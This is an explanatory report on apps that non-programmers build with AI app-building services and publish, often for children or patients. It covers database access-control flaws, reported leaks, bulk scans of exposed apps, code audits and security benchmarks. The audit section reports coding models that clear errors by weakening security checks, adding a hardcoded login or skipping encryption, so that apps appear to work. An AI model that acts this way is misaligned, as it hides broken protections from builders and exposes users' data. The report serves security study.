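# Who Checks AI-Written Apps That Non-Experts Publish for Children and Other Vulnerable Users

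## How software gets built and published without an expert

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI model and accepting the code after reading little or none of it. Some people who work this way are programmers in a hurry, but many others cannot program. Companies such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 sell app-building services for people who cannot program. The customer types a description, an AI model writes the app, and the service publishes it at a web address, often the same day.

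Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, he had called English "the hot new programming language", according to Communications of the ACM. His 2025 post described a way of working in which one could "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment. If a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He was a very experienced programmer and could have read the code, but chose not to. He thought the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

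The term "vibe coding" soon stopped implying a skilled author or a throwaway project. By March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) was explaining it as a way for people who don't know how to code to make apps and websites. That same month, the software developer Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were using the term for any code written with AI help, including code that a professional had reviewed and tested. Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025, and the definition quoted in Kolirin's *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year* (2025) is loose enough to cover both uses.

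The second drift matters more to who checks the code. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, keeps the narrow sense and uses "agentic programming" for programmers who let a model write everything but still review the result. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, use the broad sense, in which the amount of human review varies. Even Willison, who had firmly separated the two practices, admitted in May 2026 that they had started to converge in his own work. So the label alone doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Usually no one has when the builder, the person who asks for the app and publishes it, cannot program.

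### From a request to a public link

In an invented example, a primary-school teacher wants her seven-year-old pupils to practise reading at home. She opens an app-building service and asks for an app in which children hear a word, tap the matching picture and collect stars, with a page where she can see how each child is doing. Her request does not mention databases, accounts or privacy.

The service adds material to her request that she never sees, such as standing instructions and the project's existing files. The software that does this, called the harness, also gives tools to the AI model that writes the code (the coding model). In the usual sequence described by Jha and colleagues, the model plans the work and writes code, and the system carries out the model's tool calls, for instance to install a package or query a database. The system then builds and tests the result and returns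 any errors so the model can try again. At higher levels of autonomy, the loop also includes publishing the result.

In the teacher's case the loop produces a set of screens, which run in the child's browser, and a back end, which runs on a server and holds the data. She asked to see each child's progress, so the app has to remember names and scores between sessions, and the coding model sets up a database with a table of pupils. She never opens the database. She taps through the preview, asks for bigger stars, pastes in one error message and presses "Publish". Then she sends the link to 28 families. A colleague forwards it to another school, where teachers open accounts and add their own classes.

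Several companies may be behind that button. Lovable runs on Anthropic's model Claude, though Lovable says it also uses other models, and it sets up an app's back end through the database provider Supabase, according to Sacra's *Lovable creates exportable codebases for engineers*. In this arrangement the database provider stores the pupils' names, and the teacher may be the only person who has looked at the app.

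Jha and colleagues sort such arrangements into six levels, from zero to five, by what the human must approve. At level zero, a programmer approves each suggested line. At level four, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a deployed app. The teacher is roughly at level four, and she can't see most of what she is approving.

### Who can read the table of pupils

Each row of the table holds a child's name, reading level and latest score, and the account number of the child's teacher. When the teacher opens her progress page, code in her browser sends the database a request that amounts to "return the rows where the teacher is number 417". In a common design, the browser sends this straight to the database's public address, along with a key that identifies the app. Every visitor's browser needs the address and the key, so neither is secret. Anyone can use the browser's built-in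 developer tools to copy the request, delete the part about teacher 417 and send it again as a request for every row.

Nothing on the page can prevent that, because the stranger is no longer using it. The protection has to be in the database, usually as row-level security, which is a set of rules that set who may read or change each record. In Supabase, the condition for this table could be as short as `teacher_id = auth.uid()`, which means that the account ID in the row must match the account sending the request.

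The coding model might leave that rule out or write a faulty one, such as `auth.uid() is not null`, which lets in anyone who has signed in. A stranger can open an account in a minute, but the faulty rule can look like protection because it blocks visitors who don't have one.

| Rule on the table | Teacher's own page shows | Stranger asking for every row receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the row's teacher must match the account | Her 28 pupils | Nothing |
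| Missing | Her 28 pupils | Every pupil in every class |
| Faulty: any signed-in account may read | Her 28 pupils | Nothing at first, then every pupil after signing up |

The middle column is the same in every row because the teacher's page requests only her own pupils, and all three databases return them. She could test the app for a week and learn nothing about the rule. If the rule were too strict, though, she would see an empty class list at once. She would report it, and the coding model would loosen something. Feedback from the screen therefore leads only to more access.

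Security specialists call a flaw like this broken access control, meaning that people can read or change data they should not be able to reach. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites a real case, officially recorded as CVE-2025-48757, in which databases behind sites generated by Lovable had insufficient row-level security. Attackers could reach user data without logging in, and the record gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

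An app that stores nothing on a server avoids this problem. Willison praised Claude Artifacts, an early tool from Anthropic, because it ran code in a locked-down frame that could not contact other sites. A reading game built that way would have no table of pupils to expose, but it would also lack the progress page, which was half of what the teacher asked for.

### The checks that drop out

A conventional software team would have had more people check the reading app. Someone writes down the requirements, including which data the app needs and what it must never do. A second programmer reads the code. Testers try wrong inputs, old tablets and two users at once, and someone with security training looks for ways to break in. A publisher of reading software would want a literacy specialist to check the words and sounds, just as the maker of a dosage calculator would want a pharmacist to check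 it. A regulator must also approve some products before release, including certain medical software. Plenty of commercial software is released without some of these checks, but a professional who skips a security review at least knows that such reviews exist.

Vibe coding, by definition, skips code review. Willison's rule for serious work is that he won't commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else, and the teacher couldn't explain any of hers. Human security review is also lost, although a service can run an automated scan instead. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding to help people run* (2026) lists automatic and scheduled security scanning among its recent features. The only testing left is the builder trying the app by hand and whatever tests the coding model runs on its own work.

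Requirements shrink to a few typed sentences, but the person typing them may understand the need better than any analyst would. Lovable makes this argument for its product, saying that "those closest to a problem" should be able to solve it, and the argument is fair for a teacher who knows which of her pupils confuse b and d. Whether a subject expert takes part depends on who happens to build the app. The teacher may well be an expert in early reading, but a parent who builds the same app probably isn't, and the teacher may not be one either once she adds exercises for dyslexic pupils. A builder who has never heard of a rule is also unlikely to ask a regulator whether it applies.

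Any check that does happen also goes out of date quickly. Fowler warns that asking a model to enhance an app can introduce errors even in unrelated parts of the code. If a friend with security training reviewed the reading app in September, and the teacher asked for a new badge in October, the review no longer covers the version the children are using.

What remains is judgement by looking. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, define vibe coding partly by this: developers validate the result by observing what it does, without working through the code line by line. Their formal model gives the human two abilities. One turns needs into instructions. The other is an evaluation function,

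$$\mathcal{H}_{eval}: \mathcal{O} \to \{0,1\} \times \mathcal{F},$$

which takes an output from the set $\mathcal{O}$ and gives back a verdict (reject or accept) together with some feedback from the set $\mathcal{F}$. If the screen is the only output the builder observes, two apps with identical screens must get the same verdict. The correct, missing and faulty database rules are exactly such a case, and more care on the teacher's part would not separate them. She would need a different kind of output to look at, such as the result of a stranger's request.

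### Working, correct and safe

"Does the app work?" runs together three matters that need separate verification.

The app has to work, which means the sound plays, the tap registers, the star appears and the score is still there the next day. This is the part a builder can judge best without help, at least on her own device.

The app's subject matter has to be right, including anything it teaches, calculates or advises. Suppose the reading app's synthetic voice gives the letter c its name, "see", when a child sounding out "cat" needs the hard sound. The app runs perfectly but teaches the child something that gets in the way of reading. Fowler's remark that errors in AI-written software "may not be manifest to the user" applies especially to subject-matter errors.

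The app also has to be safe for its users and their data. Safety covers both the table of pupils and what the app exposes a child to, such as an open chat box, a link to an outside video site, or a public leaderboard that names the slowest readers in the class.

An app that passes one of these tests may still fail another. It could clear a security scan but teach the wrong sounds, or leave its database open to anyone even though a literacy specialist approved every word. The tests require skills that hardly overlap, so a builder who wanted all three done would probably need to ask more than one person.

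Users of ordinary software make up for some of the missing checks. They notice that a total is wrong, complain, leave a bad review or go elsewhere. Vulnerable users, meaning people poorly placed to notice or resist a faulty app, mostly can't do this. The seven-year-old is using the reading app because she does not yet know which sound the letter makes, and a patient may open a dosage calculator because he does not know the right dose. Someone in crisis may be in no state to weigh up the advice on the screen. Often someone else chose the app, as the teacher did for the child's homework. Parents could step in, but they see the same screens as the teacher. Even an expert adult would not notice the open database without looking for it, so the child's disadvantage there is mainly that she had no say over whether her name went into the table.

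Programmers who like vibe coding tend to set conditions that children and other vulnerable users cannot meet. Fowler would mostly limit it to software used by its author or by close collaborators "who understand and accept the risks involved". Willison is more supportive of beginners building their own tools, but still asks them to keep the stakes low and to check with someone more experienced before sharing anything that other people might use.

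### How many people build this way

Lovable publishes the most figures. According to Deng and colleagues, it reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. In the newest count, from November, the company's head of growth reported 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion monthly visits to apps built with the service (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). Anthropic's case study on Lovable gives a higher figure of over 200,000 projects a day. These numbers come from the company, and Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, noted that an earlier set, from June, was self-reported and unaudited.

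That June set came from Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which reported that 80% of the people building on the service described their roles as non-technical. Nearly two-thirds came from outside the technology industry, from fields including education and healthcare.

Not every project becomes a published app. Deng and colleagues collected vibe-coded applications from the code-sharing site GitHub. Nearly all were web apps, which people can open on a phone through a link without using an app store, though app store submissions have grown too. About 11% of the web apps had a live public version. If the same share of Lovable's projects went live, that would add about 135,000 new apps each week. Lovable's share may well be different, because the sample contained only open-source code that met the researchers' thresholds for size and documentation, and some of it was made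 with a different tool, Claude Code.

None of these figures shows how many of the apps are meant for children or patients. Lovable breaks its figures down by the builder's occupation and industry, and someone in healthcare may be building a staff rota rather than an app for patients. Lovable's August funding announcement does include individual customer stories, such as one about a product for nursing schools that a vice-president at the staffing company Nursa built in a weekend.

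## Reported leaks and scans of live apps

In February 2026 the tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan tested an app built with Lovable that teachers used to set exams. Lovable also hosted the app and featured it on a showcase page, where it drew more than 100,000 views. Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, and the app exposed the records of 18,697 users. His account, reposted as *Lovable App Exposes 18 000 Users*, describes a few hours of testing and lists students at two American universities and schools in Europe, Africa and Asia among the users.

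The worst flaw was a reversed access check that blocked logged-in users and let in anyone who wasn't logged in. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes Khan's summary of the logic as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". Anyone who wasn't logged in could view all the user data, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk e-mails, and access courses and grade submissions.

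Unlike the missing database rule in the reading app, a reversed check also fails for legitimate users, so someone should notice it. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that this check did block them. But the app had thousands of accounts and a place on the showcase, so the screens people used every day presumably didn't depend on the check. Khan thought the bug "might have slipped through AI code generation without proper review". That seems right, since a programmer reading that one line would have had a good chance of catching it.

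The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that about a quarter of the accounts (4,538) belonged to students, including some at UC Berkeley and UC Davis. The leak exposed the full personal information of 870 users. The Next Web says only that minors were "likely" on the platform, but *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* lists students from K-12 schools (American primary and secondary schools) among the people in the data, so some of those students were almost certainly under 18.

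Khan reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed his ticket without responding. After the technology news site The Register began looking into the story, a Lovable spokesperson said that every project comes with a free security scan before publishing, and that builders decide whether to act on its recommendations. Khan replied that a platform that promotes an app to 100,000 people shares the liability.

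Lovable's answer does not make clear whether the scan missed the problem or flagged it and the builder ignored the warning. Software can easily check whether a table has any access rules, but it is harder to detect that a rule's condition is the reverse of what the builder needed.

### Hospitals, schools and a children's care home

Most of the other health and school cases come from security firms that searched for exposed apps in bulk, and the firms describe each app in a line or two. Red Access, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found an app containing conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). A hospital's app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, along with complaints and staff schedules. A school's app held lesson recordings, student data and a teacher's timetable.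 Axios independently verified several of Red Access's findings, including a health company's list of active clinical trials in the UK, but lists these three separately, as findings by Red Access.

*Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another firm, Claroc, found a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital network and a briefing from an intensive-care unit with one patient's laboratory values. The patient probably never saw the app, which a member of staff may well have made for colleagues. In such cases, the vulnerable person is someone whose details another person typed in, and she has even less chance than a user of noticing a problem.

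Little has been reported about leaks from apps for young children. Patients may have used the children's care app themselves, but the one-line description is too brief to confirm this. The exam platform is much better documented, but the institutions named in the coverage are universities. Reports may be scarce partly because the scanning firms search by web domain or database provider and don't sort their findings by audience. A reading game for 28 families is also unlikely to make the news, even if its database exposes personal data.

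Vibe-coded apps for a general audience have had larger leaks. The Next Web reports that the social network Moltbook launched in January 2026 with no row-level security on its database, and that this exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software, and 35,000 e-mail addresses within three days.

An app can also leak data through a flaw in the service that hosts it. On 20 April 2026 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in Lovable's interface that let anyone with a free account fetch other users' source code and database credentials in as few as five requests. It affected projects created before November 2025, including one belonging to the Danish non-profit Connected Women in AI, whose data included real names and job titles. The researcher had reported the flaw on 3 March. Lovable fixed it for new projects but not existing ones, and closed a follow-up report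 as a duplicate.

Lovable first denied there had been a breach and called the exposure intentional. It then blamed its documentation and the company that handles its bug reports, and apologised in part later the same day. A builder would not have found this flaw by testing her own app, however carefully, because it was in Lovable's systems.

### Apps that open for anyone

Several security firms have tried to measure how common exposure is. The crudest test is to visit an app's address without signing in. In November 2026, Claroc tried this with 37,571 apps made with Grok Build, the app-building service of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and 35,578 of them (94.7%) opened.

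Most of the open apps were harmless, such as games, landing pages and calculators, and people who publish games usually want strangers to play them. Claroc judged that about 10% of the open apps contained internal or personal data and that about 2% were serious or critical. Extrapolating from a sample, it estimated that 650 to 800 apps held private data.

The private apps became findable through Grok's sharing settings. Grok apps stay private until someone shares them, when the publishing dialogue offers three audiences: anyone with the link, invited users, or only the builder. "Anyone with the link" was the default in Claroc's paid account. Each app gets its own subdomain, and after the first visit that name ends up in passive DNS databases, which are searchable records of addresses that computers have looked up. In practice, anyone who searches these databases can find the app, even without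 being given the link.

SpaceXSI answered that publishing takes several steps and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". Claroc replied that extra clicks protect nobody if the last screen already has "everyone" selected. The employees' default can't have been a complete safeguard either, since 24 of the open apps came from staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X. One was an advertising offer to a US federal agency, marked as confidential.

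Claroc also built its own app and asked Grok, a coding model, to write a team login. The login added anyone with a Google account to the team before checking whether they were a member, so any stranger could read, change and delete records. This is nearly the same mistake as the reading app's rule that admits every signed-in account.

Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting company Netlify publish customers' apps on their own web domains by default, so Red Access searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other search terms. News reports describe the results differently. Axios reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. The magazine WIRED, as summarised in PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), described the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security, of which close to 2,000 appeared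 to expose private data. If 380,000 is the right base for both, the sensitive share is about 1.3% by Axios's account and about 0.5% by WIRED's.

The companies that host the apps objected, with some justification. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, pointed out that an app its owner has made public is supposed to be reachable. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Wix, which owns Base44, added that anyone could create an app and fill it with realistic fake data. WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw was as real or sensitive as it appeared.

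Red Access also has some evidence for its claims. It contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed, and it showed WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked its researchers for the warning.

### Databases that answer anyone

Other scans bypassed the page and put the question to the database directly, much as a stranger would in the reading app.

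The best-known early case dates from March 2025. According to *Vibe Break Chapter IV*, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Lovable's competitor Replit, was trying out a LinkedIn profile generator built with Lovable. He altered the app's requests, removed the proof of who was sending them, and got access to the entire user database. A study that May found that 170 of 1,645 sampled Lovable apps, about 10%, let anyone reach personal information. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), says that strangers could both read and write to the apps' database tables. Lovable disputes the record, but it conceded on X at the time that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security", as quoted in Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*.

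The Next Web also reports that about 70% of Lovable apps had row-level security switched off entirely. It gives no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with a scan that found readable personal information in 10% of apps, so it deserves little weight.

UpGuard, a cybersecurity company, published a far bigger scan in September 2026. It collected about 300,000 sites that showed signs of using Supabase. According to the security vendor Abbi Labs, UpGuard found them through a catalogue of the technologies that websites run on and Google's data on sites that Chrome users visit. For each site, UpGuard's researchers used the public address and key to ask the database for a table called `users`. If the database had no such table, the error message sometimes named another table that was open.

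UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 databases, about 5% of the sites. Of those databases, 9,104 appeared to hold personal data. News reports tended to state this more firmly than the method allows. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) says that more than half the databases contained such data. But UpGuard did not download them all. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the researchers mostly looked at table layouts and field names. With that method, a field named `date_of_birth` in an abandoned prototype would look the same as one in a busy clinic's records.

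UpGuard checked a few databases more closely and found real data on a large scale. A service for creators of adult content exposed data on 65,467 users, including dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment information. A service for people moving to Canada exposed nearly 5,000 client records, including 884 passwords in plain text. A database linked to an African country's consular service exposed the addresses, some of them temporary, of 25,000 people. UpGuard notified the owners where it had confirmed a substantial leak. The scan covered sites using Supabase in general, and professional developers use Supabase too, so the 5% isn't a rate for vibe-coded apps.

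The scan by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, is more specific to apps of that kind. The firm worked with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published the story in November 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It examined the 34,545 that stored their data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to the visitor's browser on the first visit, without any login, and in 7,403 the entries included e-mail addresses. The researchers then made more read-only requests with the same public key but did not copy whole databases, so more data may be exposed than they retrieved.

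Their examples included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and a forum with over 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Lovable-Apps* that, according to the firm's own report, some of the e-mail addresses are public contact addresses or test data, and the projects in Common Crawl don't represent all Lovable apps. Lovable called the matter an industry-wide problem.

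Lovable has a point, since the pattern isn't limited to its apps. A smaller scan, Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), covered Supabase-backed apps from five AI tools and found a critical flaw in 173 of them, or 16%. The 98% in its title is the share of apps with at least one finding, and about half of the 6,185 findings were low-severity or informational.

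### Why the shares run from 1% to 95%

| Scan | What the firm or researcher examined | What counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable scan, May 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps | Anyone could reach personal information | 170 | 10% |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets from four services | Sensitive corporate data, as Axios describes it | About 5,000 | 1% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | At least one critical flaw | 173 | 16% |
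| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | A table that strangers could read | 16,326 | 5% |
| UpGuard, same sites | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | A readable database with signs of personal data | 9,104 | 3% |
| Claroc, November 2026 | 37,571 Grok Build apps | Opened without sign-in | 35,578 | 95% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Sent database entries without login | 24,664 | 71% |
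| Crissy Field, same projects | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Entries included e-mail addresses | 7,403 | 21% |

Much of the spread comes from what each firm counted. Crissy Field's 71% would include a harmless case such as a restaurant site that sends every visitor its menu from a database, and Claroc's 95% includes every public game. Counting only cases that involve personal or sensitive data lowers the figures to 21% for Crissy Field and to between 2% and 10% for Claroc, depending on how sensitive the data has to be.

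The 7,403 projects with e-mail addresses make up under 5% of all 159,041 Lovable projects that Crissy Field found. This lower figure counts every project without Supabase as leaking nothing, although Crissy Field didn't test those. The 21% also doesn't apply to Lovable's weekly count of new projects, because that count includes unpublished projects and ones without a database.

The way each firm found its apps also biases its results up or down. Red Access's finds can't be used to estimate the exposure rate among ordinary apps, because search terms can be chosen to find apps that mention invoices or patients. The finds also leave out apps that builders moved to their own domains, and Dor Zvi, who leads Red Access, thinks there are probably thousands of such apps exposed. Common Crawl contains pages that its crawler could reach, which favours apps that other sites link to.

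If the teacher's reading app had no access rule on its table of pupils, several of these scans could miss the leak. Claroc's first test would reveal nothing, because the page is meant to open for every family. Red Access would find the app only if a search engine had indexed it. Common Crawl might well have no copy, since the teacher sent the link privately. UpGuard would request a table called `users`. The teacher's table may have another name, in which case UpGuard would count the leak only if the error message revealed that name. If Crissy Field did read the table, it would count the app among the 24,664 but not the 7,403, because the rows hold children's names and reading levels, and probably no e-mail addresses.

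Most of these scans would miss the faulty version of the rule that lets in anyone who has signed up, because the scanners requested data without creating an account. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, quoting WIRED, reports that Red Access did include some apps that admitted visitors with any e-mail address. Claroc found its example only because it had built the app itself.

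The published shares are too high in some ways, because they count test data and deliberately public pages, and too low in others. I don't think anyone could responsibly use them to make an estimate for apps used by children.

### Who runs the scans, and what exposure proves

Almost everyone who produced these numbers had a commercial reason to do so. Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps and advertises them at the end of its report. Crissy Field sells security checks, and Red Access came across the exposed apps while researching employees' unauthorised use of AI tools for its customers. UpGuard and Symbiotic Security are also security vendors. Palmer worked for one of Lovable's rivals.

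That is a reason to distrust the headlines more than the counts. Claroc published its method and the figures that make its 95% look less alarming. Crissy Field disclosed the two main weaknesses of its sample. Red Access's findings are harder to assess because the companies best placed to check its list said they hadn't received one.

Scans of this kind can show that a stranger could have taken the data, but not that anyone did. According to Handelsblatt, for example, thieves could have exploited the weakness in Lovable apps for at least a year. A lack of reports from builders is also poor evidence that nobody took anything, because a stranger's request for every row looks much like the requests that the app's own page sends all day, and a builder who has never opened her database is unlikely to look through its logs.

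Joel Margolis, a security researcher who commented on the Red Access findings, noted that an exposed app may contain placeholders or synthetic test records rather than real data. He still thought the problem was real and widespread, because the tools "do what you ask them to do" and people without a security background don't know to ask for protection.

### The same mistakes by professional teams

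Professional developers also leave databases open, and did so before the term "vibe coding" existed. Google's Firebase depends on access rules, much like Supabase in the reading app. In March 2024, *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) described how security researchers had scanned for Firebase apps with faulty rules. They found over 124 million unprotected records across about 900 apps, including 106 million e-mail addresses and 20 million passwords, many in plain text. The apps exposed nearly 140,000 records each on average, far more than a typical weekend project would hold.

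Professional suppliers still make the same mistake. *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CitySourced, which sells software to governments, left a database open to anyone with a browser, exposing 42 million documents, thousands of them full of personal information. Zvi compares the vibe-coded leaks to an earlier wave in which companies such as Verizon left files open in Amazon's cloud storage. Many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing default settings for those leaks.

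Margolis had recently found that a commercial AI chat toy exposed 50,000 conversations with children on a website with essentially no security controls. This is the clearest leak of children's own words in this material, though PPC Land treats it as separate from the vibe-coded apps.

These comparisons show that professional developers also leave databases open, but not whether vibe-coded apps leak more often. Crissy Field, Claroc and Red Access looked only at apps made or hosted with particular services and had no comparison group of conventionally built apps. UpGuard's sample mixes the two kinds. The Firebase researchers reported how many faulty apps they found, but calculating a rate also requires the number they tested. I would guess that vibe-coded apps do worse because fewer people look at them before release, but the scans can't confirm it.

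Leaks often stay open after they are reported. The Firebase researchers contacted site owners, but only 24% of them fixed the fault. After Claroc's report, SpaceXSI took down the 24 apps made by its own and X's staff but left the other open apps online, so Claroc began writing to the affected organisations itself. A hospital network may have someone whose job is to read such a letter, but the teacher might reasonably take an e-mail about her open database for a scam if it came from a security company she had never heard of.

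## Audits and benchmark tests of generated code

External scans catch only flaws that show up in a simple request. Deng and colleagues could look deeper because they had the source code as well as the live sites. They audited 200 vibe-coded web apps and confirmed at least one exploitable flaw in 182 (91%).

The apps came from GitHub, where AI tools leave traces in the projects they work on. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaves a configuration folder, and Lovable enters its own name as the page's author. The researchers searched for such traces and found 74,800 projects. They dropped those that were very small, very large or barely documented, along with tutorials and similar projects, which left 38,078.

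In many of those projects, AI had only helped a human programmer. To count as vibe-coded, a project had to start with an AI-written commit (a saved batch of changes), and AI had to have written at least 90% of it. Many AI tools sign their commits. When a signature was missing, the researchers relied on the style of the commit message, because AI-written messages often open with an emoji and continue in neat bullet points. This method could misclassify human programmers who write in the same style. In total, 9,041 projects qualified.

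Of these, 984 were web apps with a working public address. The researchers audited only live apps so that the flaws would be ones real visitors faced. They drew 200 at random because auditing all 984 would have taken too much computing and manual checking.

Two AI agents, one of them Claude Code, each examined every app twice under different sets of security instructions. The four reports per app listed a total of 11,150 suspected flaws. An AI model merged the many repeats and removed items that nobody could act on, leaving 2,125. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and, where it seemed it could, tried a harmless test request on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers read the code and checked the site for each remaining item, and they kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

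A builder who ran the same four audits on her own app would get about 56 warnings on average. About six would be distinct, real flaws, and she would have no good way to pick them out.

The researchers rated 65.77% of the confirmed flaws as high or critical. Broken access control, the kind of flaw in the reading app's database, affected 64% of the apps. The other main groups were faulty logins and injection flaws, where an app treats a visitor's input as code.

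An earlier version of the paper provides a rough check on these numbers. It sampled 200 apps with a looser threshold of 85% AI-written code and reported flaws in 180 of them, or 90%, close to the current version's 91%. But it rated 76.7% of the flaws as high or critical and found broken access control in 75.5% of apps. Both shares are about 11 points lower in the current version, which suggests that they depend more on the sample and the researchers' judgement than the overall share of apps with flaws does.

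### Eight ways the flaws got in

For each flaw, two researchers read the code, its comments and its change history, and wrote down in their own words why the flaw had arisen. They then grouped these explanations into eight categories.

| How the flaw arose | What happened | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules nobody stated | The app needed a protection that the request didn't mention, and the model left it out | 55.5% |
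| Demo-quality design | The model built something that looked finished, with weak or fake protection | 14.7% |
| Changes not carried through | The model added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it | 9.3% |
| Fixes that disabled a protection | The model cleared an error by weakening a check | 8.4% |
| Steps left to the user | The model relied on the builder to do a security task | 6.1% |
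| Forgotten to-dos | The model put a protection off until later and never added it | 4.2% |
| Hallucination | The model relied on something that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The builder asked for something unsafe | 0.8% |

The missing rule in the reading app belongs in the first row because the teacher never mentioned privacy. Only 0.8% of the flaws came from builders who asked for something unsafe, so warning builders against such requests would prevent very few flaws.

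One forgotten to-do left an app's sign-in page without a password check. The page asked for an e-mail address and a password, but it looked up the account by the address alone and let the visitor in. A comment in the code deferred the check until the database had a field for passwords and included the line "For now, just log them in." Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a user's e-mail address could sign in as that user. Correct passwords also worked, so the page seemed normal to the builder.

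Another app saved backups of its database, including names, e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords, as files in the project folder. The builder published these files on GitHub with the rest of the code. The design relied on the builder to leave them out, which an experienced programmer would probably have done out of habit.

The fixes that disabled a protection support the earlier concern about feedback from the screen. In one case, an error in Supabase's login system blocked access, so the agent added a second login with a fixed password written into the code. The app worked again, so the builder had no reason to complain.

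Hallucination may look surprisingly rare in published apps because most invented functions crash the app and someone fixes them during development. The ones that reach the public fail silently. One app called an encryption function that doesn't exist, caught the resulting error and continued without encrypting its secrets.

The researchers worked from code and change histories, without the builders' conversations with the AI, so they had to infer that a rule was "unstated". Some builders may have asked for a protection and not received it. The division between the eight kinds is therefore less certain than the percentages make it appear.

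### From one function to a whole app

Benchmark tests give coding models the same tasks and grade the results. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the tasks vary greatly in size.

The test with the smallest tasks comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in which a model completes a single function from a comment describing what it should do. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for one of four kinds of flaw. About 55% of the answers were secure. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring highest at 68%.

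Pass rates varied widely by type of security flaw. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in an app's activity records. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each type the test included.

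SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses larger tasks. Its 200 tasks come from 108 real Python projects in which someone once fixed a security flaw (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). The researchers remove the affected feature and have an agent rewrite it from a description. Hidden tests then check whether the feature works and whether the old flaw is back. The security company Endor Labs tests new commercial models on these tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, with working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 37.4% (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). Therefore, 57% of its working solutions still contained the flaw.

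*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing entire back ends, which is closer to what happens when someone publishes an app from an app-building service. It set 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios and attacked the results with exploits written by experts. Even the best model's solutions were wrong or insecure 62% of the time, and about half of the correct ones were insecure, according to the *BaxBench* website. These figures are from early 2025, so the models tested are several generations old.

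Tenzai, a security startup, tested complete apps. It gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) identical prompts for three apps and found 69 flaws in the 15 results, SecurityWeek reported. Holmes and McLaughlin write in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that the flaws could let attackers trick the sites into sending them money or leaking sensitive data. Tenzai had hoped to learn which tool was the most secure but found no clear winner.

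None of the 15 apps had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. How they avoided cross-site scripting helps explain why this result differs so much from Veracode's 15%. According to a talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), the agents' code often failed to clean up visitors' input, but the ready-made software it used to display pages made the input harmless. A test of one function in isolation can count the missing clean-up as a flaw even where the rest of an app would have made up for it.

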